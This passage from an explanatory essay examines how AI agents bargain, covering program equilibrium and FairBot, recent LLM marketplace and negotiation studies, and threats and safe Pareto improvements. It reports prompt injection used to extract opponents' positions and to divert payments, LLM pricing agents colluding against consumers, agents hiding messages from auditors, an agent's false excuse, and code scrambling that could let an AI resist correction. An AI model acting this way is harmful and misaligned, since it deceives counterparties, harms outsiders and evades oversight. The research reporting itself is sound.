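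This equilibrium is very fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two programs that follow the same rule but are written in different programming languages also defect against each other. *Cooperation Without Communication* relies on two copies of one program making the same move, but programs from different companies will rarely be copies.

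Critch considers a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough. This case is harder to predict because each copy seems to need the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them initially got it wrong.

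The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and write □p for "p has a proof". Löb's theorem can be written as

□(□p → p) → □p.

By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of p would make p true, then one can prove p itself. One can prove that FairBot meets this condition just by analysing its code. If p has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. Therefore p has a proof, and both copies find it.

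Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length and used it to derive a broader result, which appeared in its final form in 2019. Two programs will cooperate, even if their code is quite different, under the following conditions:

- Each can read the other's source code.
- Each cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other will cooperate with it.
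- Each program's limit rises fast enough with the length of the other's code.
- The limits are large enough to begin with, and the proof system can encode statements and proofs compactly enough.

The theorem guarantees that some limit on proof length is large enough, but that limit may be far beyond what any real computer could handle. Critch's illustration allows proofs of 10^100 characters. The result also restricts only the length of the proofs, not the time it takes to find them. Having the code of an AI system whose behaviour comes from training does not mean that anyone can prove much about what it will do. Critch and Krueger note that, besides cooperation, programs that can read each other's code can reach some equilibria of mutual defection that closed programs could not.

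The owner must also run the program that the other side has read. Direction 28, called reimplementation security, aims to stop individual stakeholders from modifying AI systems in ways that would endanger the others. One method is to scramble a program's code so that outsiders can run the program without understanding how it works. Scrambling makes the code harder to alter but also hides what a program like FairBot needs to read. Critch and Krueger also warn that a harmful AI system could use such techniques to prevent people from correcting it.

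*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) calls for research on programs that read each other's code, whether or not their designers are in equilibrium. This differs from the standards committee, whose members choose the rules first and then the best strategy under them. Programs already in use may interact even if their designers never planned for it.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

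Better cooperation can harm those outside it. Dafoe and colleagues point out that online reputation systems help criminals trade with each other, and that pricing algorithms may learn to collude without communicating. In the telephone auction, carriers with better negotiating agents might find it easier to collude against their customers.

The same skills can serve coercion, the use of threats or force to get something from others. An agent that understands another's needs also knows its weaknesses, and a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. But researchers can't simply remove the means of coercion, because cooperation often relies on punishment. For example, a legal contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it.

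Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will tend to make people better off overall. They first argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. But that harm need not be small. When telephone carriers collude, their customers lose as much as the carriers gain, and more if the higher price discourages some calls. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the strength of this argument depends on the circumstances.

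They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Chicken is a counterexample, because if both drivers get better at committing to go straight, they crash. Dafoe and colleagues think the argument is strongest where coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence and note that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived. That record is encouraging, but a single failure of deterrence could reverse it.

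Their last, historical argument is that large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small, hostile ones, since cells combined into organisms and tribes grew into cities and states. This is evidence about which groups spread, but it doesn't show that the people they conquered or absorbed benefited.

Much therefore depends on how widely the gains are shared. If telephone customers had agents as capable as the carriers', the customers might detect the collusion or bargain as a group. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest favouring tools that help cooperation more than coercion, such as contracts rather than one-sided commitments. A contract gives some protection to those who sign it, but a price-fixing agreement between carriers is also a contract, and customers have no say in it.

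Critch and Krueger suggest that the outsiders could include most of humanity. They warn that work on open-source equilibria could be dangerous if it helps AI systems coordinate with each other while methods for coordinating with people lag behind. People might then lose their place in productive work and, with it, many of their abilities. The 1994 theory cannot represent this problem because it counts only the gains of the agents' owners and leaves out everyone else.

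Direction 29 is a search for "human-compatible equilibria", roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with an AI system. Critch and Krueger describe a business owner who writes a blog to attract customers. To keep up with competitors in search rankings, she lets a marketing firm choose the layout, then choose the headlines, and finally write every post. An AI system could displace a person in the same way by being faster or making better decisions. It might also be easier to trust, because others can inspect a record of a program's reasoning but not of a person's.

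Critch and Krueger propose looking for stable roles by writing a program that predicts a person's behaviour well and checking whether it is in program equilibrium with the AI system. The result would be only as reliable as the program's predictions. A stable role is easy to find in a game that rewards a player simply for being human, and Critch and Krueger ask whether there are others.

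## Bargaining among AI agents since 2021: which ideas hold up

Rosenschein and Zlotkin developed their 1994 theory for programs that exchanged formal offers and did what their programmers told them to do. Most AI agents that bargain today run on large language models, which learn their behaviour from data and negotiate in ordinary sentences. Researchers have put such agents into markets, a tournament and blackmail scenarios. None of these studies set out to test the 1994 theory, so we can only infer what they imply for it. The models tested are also older than the best models of late 2026, which may not share all their weaknesses.

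### Public rules and private behaviour

The standards committee of 1994 cared about the protocol because the protocol would influence how each company programmed its agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where this influence is easy to see. Assistant agents shop on behalf of customers, and service agents sell for restaurants or contractors. The protocol allows five actions: searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying and collecting new messages. In the larger version, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, and its agent had to find the cheapest business that offered all of them.

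When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse with an ordinary text search. Customers' total gain also fell as the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Sonnet 4.

Agents strongly favored the proposal that arrived first. Depending on the model and the trade, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

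The telephone in the 1994 auction avoids this problem because it compares all the bids before choosing. A marketplace could similarly hold proposals until a deadline and deliver them together. Bansal and colleagues did not try this, but it might work, since the stronger models showed almost no preference for position when they read a list of three identical businesses.

Published standards for real purchases do not specify how agents should negotiate. Google and more than 60 other organisations developed one of these standards, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. It requires a shopping agent to present two signed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A customer who will be absent can sign limits in advance, and ordinary code, not a language model, must check that the final order respects them. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute. The standard does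 not cover catalogues, changes to an order or the format of messages between the parties, although agents are expected to negotiate prices, according to AP2's overview.

AP2 therefore provides some of what the 1994 theory took for granted, such as proof of what the parties agreed, but not the rules for making offers, which were the theory's main subject. An agent with a limit of $50 can pay $50 for something it could have bought for $40 without breaking any rule.

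The first idea, that public rules shape private behaviour, holds up. But designers can't predict a rule's effect by assuming that agents compare offers sensibly. They have to test the rule on the agents that will use it.

### Whose strategy does an agent play?

In 1994 a company's engineers wrote its agent's strategy line by line, whereas the owner of a language-model agent usually writes a prompt, instructions in plain language that the model interprets. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament to find out which prompts work. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts, tested them and revised them. Their agents then bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations with one another. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed.

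Agents prompted to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more. The best all-round prompt made its agent work through its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before it started talking. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors.

Instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in a shared chat channel, with no set protocol and no human intervention, and made 186 deals for real goods. The agents of employees who had asked for hard bargaining did not pay significantly less and, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, did not sell for significantly more.

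The choice of model mattered more. In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, with equal probability. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

These findings are compatible, because Vaccaro's contestants had days to refine their prompts for a single model, while Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes. But few owners are likely to put in as much work as the contestants did, and for the rest, the supplier they choose may largely determine their agent's strategy.

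Agents also make mistakes that no owner would choose. One of the Claude agents explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. In the Microsoft market, agents running on Qwen3-14b criticised their own wrong actions while carrying them out.

All this weakens the assurance an equilibrium gives. To rely on one, a designer has to know every possible move and be confident that the agents will follow the equilibrium strategy. A learned agent may follow it in a thousand tests and then abandon it when somebody phrases an offer differently.

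Free text adds another difficulty, because a message can change how the other agent decides. A program that uses Zeuthen's rule treats an offer as a number and calculates its risk, and the offer's wording can't make it skip the calculation. A language model processes the other side's messages in much the same way as its owner's instructions. A tournament can reveal only those tricks this makes possible that entrants thought to try.

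The second idea mostly fails to describe today's agents. It would better describe an agent that used a language model to talk and ordinary code to decide which offers to make and accept.

### Lies and stolen secrets

The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro's tournament hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their positions, a technique called prompt injection. It did not rely on lying about its own position. If an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Opponents' ratings of these encounters put the agent in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning overall. The overall winner's prompt included safeguards against this kind of attack.

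Zlotkin and Rosenschein did not consider agents that an opponent could trick into revealing private information, but their approach suggests a partial remedy. Rules that reward honesty can also make stolen information less useful. In the second-price telephone auction, AT&T gains nothing by learning MCI's cost, because honest bidding is still its best choice. But when two agents haggle over a chair, a seller who learns the buyer's limit can hold out for that price.

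Bansal and colleagues tested more familiar kinds of deception. Some businesses in their market claimed false awards, such as a Michelin Guide listing, spread made-up food-poisoning scares about their rivals, or invented customer reviews. Others hid commands in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models were more vulnerable, and hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

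Claiming a false award is like claiming a phantom letter in Rosenschein's postman example, where a postman says he has a letter that doesn't exist. A penalty can deter this lie only if someone asks to see the letter. Nobody checked the claims in this market, so customers depended on their own agents to be sceptical.

Rosenschein's later work examines where such scepticism comes from. In *A (Dis-)Information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), Nitay Alon, Lion Schulz, Rosenschein and Peter Dayan simulated a buyer whose choices give a seller clues about its preferences. A buyer that can predict the seller's conclusions sometimes changes its choices to mislead the seller. A seller that expects this learns to reinterpret or ignore the clues. The agents developed both behaviours by maximising their rewards while modelling each other, without being programmed to deceive or doubt.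 Alon and colleagues proposed their defence against deception a year later.

This buyer deceives through its actions and never has to report its preferences, so a rule that rewards honest reports would not stop it. The third idea, that rules can remove the gain from lying, holds in domains where the original proofs apply and agents make formal claims that somebody can check. Nobody has shown that it holds for agents that bargain in free text.

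### How a threat changes the deal

If the postmen failed to agree, they always saved nothing. An agent that can commit itself to a threat can change what happens when there is no agreement, and this can change the deal the agents reach.

Suppose two agents have 10 units to share and both get 0 if they don't agree. If agent 1's share is x, the Nash bargaining solution maximises x × (10 − x), so each gets 5. Now suppose agent 1 commits itself to an attack if there is no deal. The attack would cost agent 1 one unit and agent 2 five, so the conflict outcome becomes −1 and −5. The solution now maximises

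(x + 1) × (15 − x),

which gives agent 1 a share of 7 and agent 2 a share of 3. Agent 1 gains 2 units from an attack that never happens. If agent 2 makes the same threat in return, the conflict outcome is −6 for each and they are back to sharing equally. But if the negotiation breaks down for some other reason, each now loses 6 units instead of nothing.

Credible commitments can also cause bargaining to break down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If both do so before either can verify what the other has done, no deal is possible. The 1994 theory needed binding commitments for its deals, but the ability to make them undermines its assumption that the outcome of conflict is fixed.

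### Making conflict less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates it with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each government appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. An armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5. Having an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, and if both armed countries demand the desert, they go to war.

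The governments can avoid this as follows:

1. They tell their representatives to do without armies and choose only between demanding and refraining.
2. They tell them to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, although it isn't.
3. The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices.
4. Whenever they would have gone to war, they have a harmless clash instead.

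| Choices | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives must value it | Without armies, real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither government has to estimate the chance of war, because the new instructions leave neither country worse off however the representatives play. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each armed representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1.

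The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of the payoffs. Each government's instructions must be visible, binding and conditional on matching instructions from the other. Otherwise one country could keep its army and take the desert. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for improvements based on promises that the other side can check by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

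A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. A surrogate goal protects the principal if talks fail, but it doesn't remove the threatener's advantage. In the numerical example above, the shares would stay at 7 and 3 because agent 2 would still bargain as if it had 5 units to lose.

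Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested surrogate goals with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in 101 threat scenarios. They wanted each model to give in to a money-burning threat exactly as often as it would to the ordinary threat. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. It worked much better to have the model identify a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Additional training worked about equally well but had more side effects. Before any of this, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. Such behavior invites threats that would never work on a rational bargainer, and the researchers had to tell the models not to give in to them.

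The desert example also depends on having a harmless substitute for war, which many games lack. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, therefore let players pay one another. In their version of chicken, if one player dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, but if the first player then pays back 3, they end up with 5 and 3. The players first choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding agreement turns each pair of choices into real actions and payments. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the new game has the same structure as the old one. If both players dare, each gets -2 instead of -9.

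With payments, which the 1994 theory ruled out, such an improvement exists whenever none of the outcomes the players might reach already has the highest possible total payoff. If some do, it exists only in special cases. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 to 9 options per player, payments made these improvements more common and more valuable.

The players still have to agree on which improvement to adopt, and each may prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make agreement harder, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains.

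Another objection is that safer conflict may encourage bigger demands. An agent that would have asked for half might ask for 60% once it knows a breakdown will do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests agents should join only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made without the arrangement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), set out conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Their result assumes agents can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, which would be hard to establish for a language model.

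The fourth idea has two parts, binding deals and a fixed conflict outcome. Deals can still be binding where an outside system enforces them, but the conflict outcome is no longer fixed once agents can make credible threats. Safe Pareto improvements can limit the damage from those threats, but they do not restore the victim's earlier bargaining position.

### Who benefits from the deal?

The fifth idea, that a good deal for the agents is good for their principals, doesn't always hold. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had an accurate model of his tastes but no information about what he owned.

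Other losses were harder to notice. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. If so, they would have no reason to switch to a better agent or complain about the rules.

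A deal can also suit both principals but harm someone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists collusion, along with miscoordination and conflict, as a way groups of AI agents can fail. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models kept prices above the competitive level, at consumers' expense, without being told to collude. Small changes in prompt wording could push prices higher.

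Safe Pareto improvements have the same limitation, since they protect only the players in the game. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a few people live in the desert, but the payoff table doesn't include them. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that a threat against one party may draw in a third, and that a simple surrogate threat may not have that effect.

The fifth idea therefore holds only if each agent's utility matches its principal's interests and the deal affects nobody else. The postmen meet both conditions, but sellers that agree on prices fail the second. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents for collusion, cites studies of agents that divide up markets and agents that hide messages in ordinary text. Signed mandates would not expose either practice. A purchase passes all of AP2's checks even if every seller charges the same inflated price, as long as that price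 is within the customer's limit.
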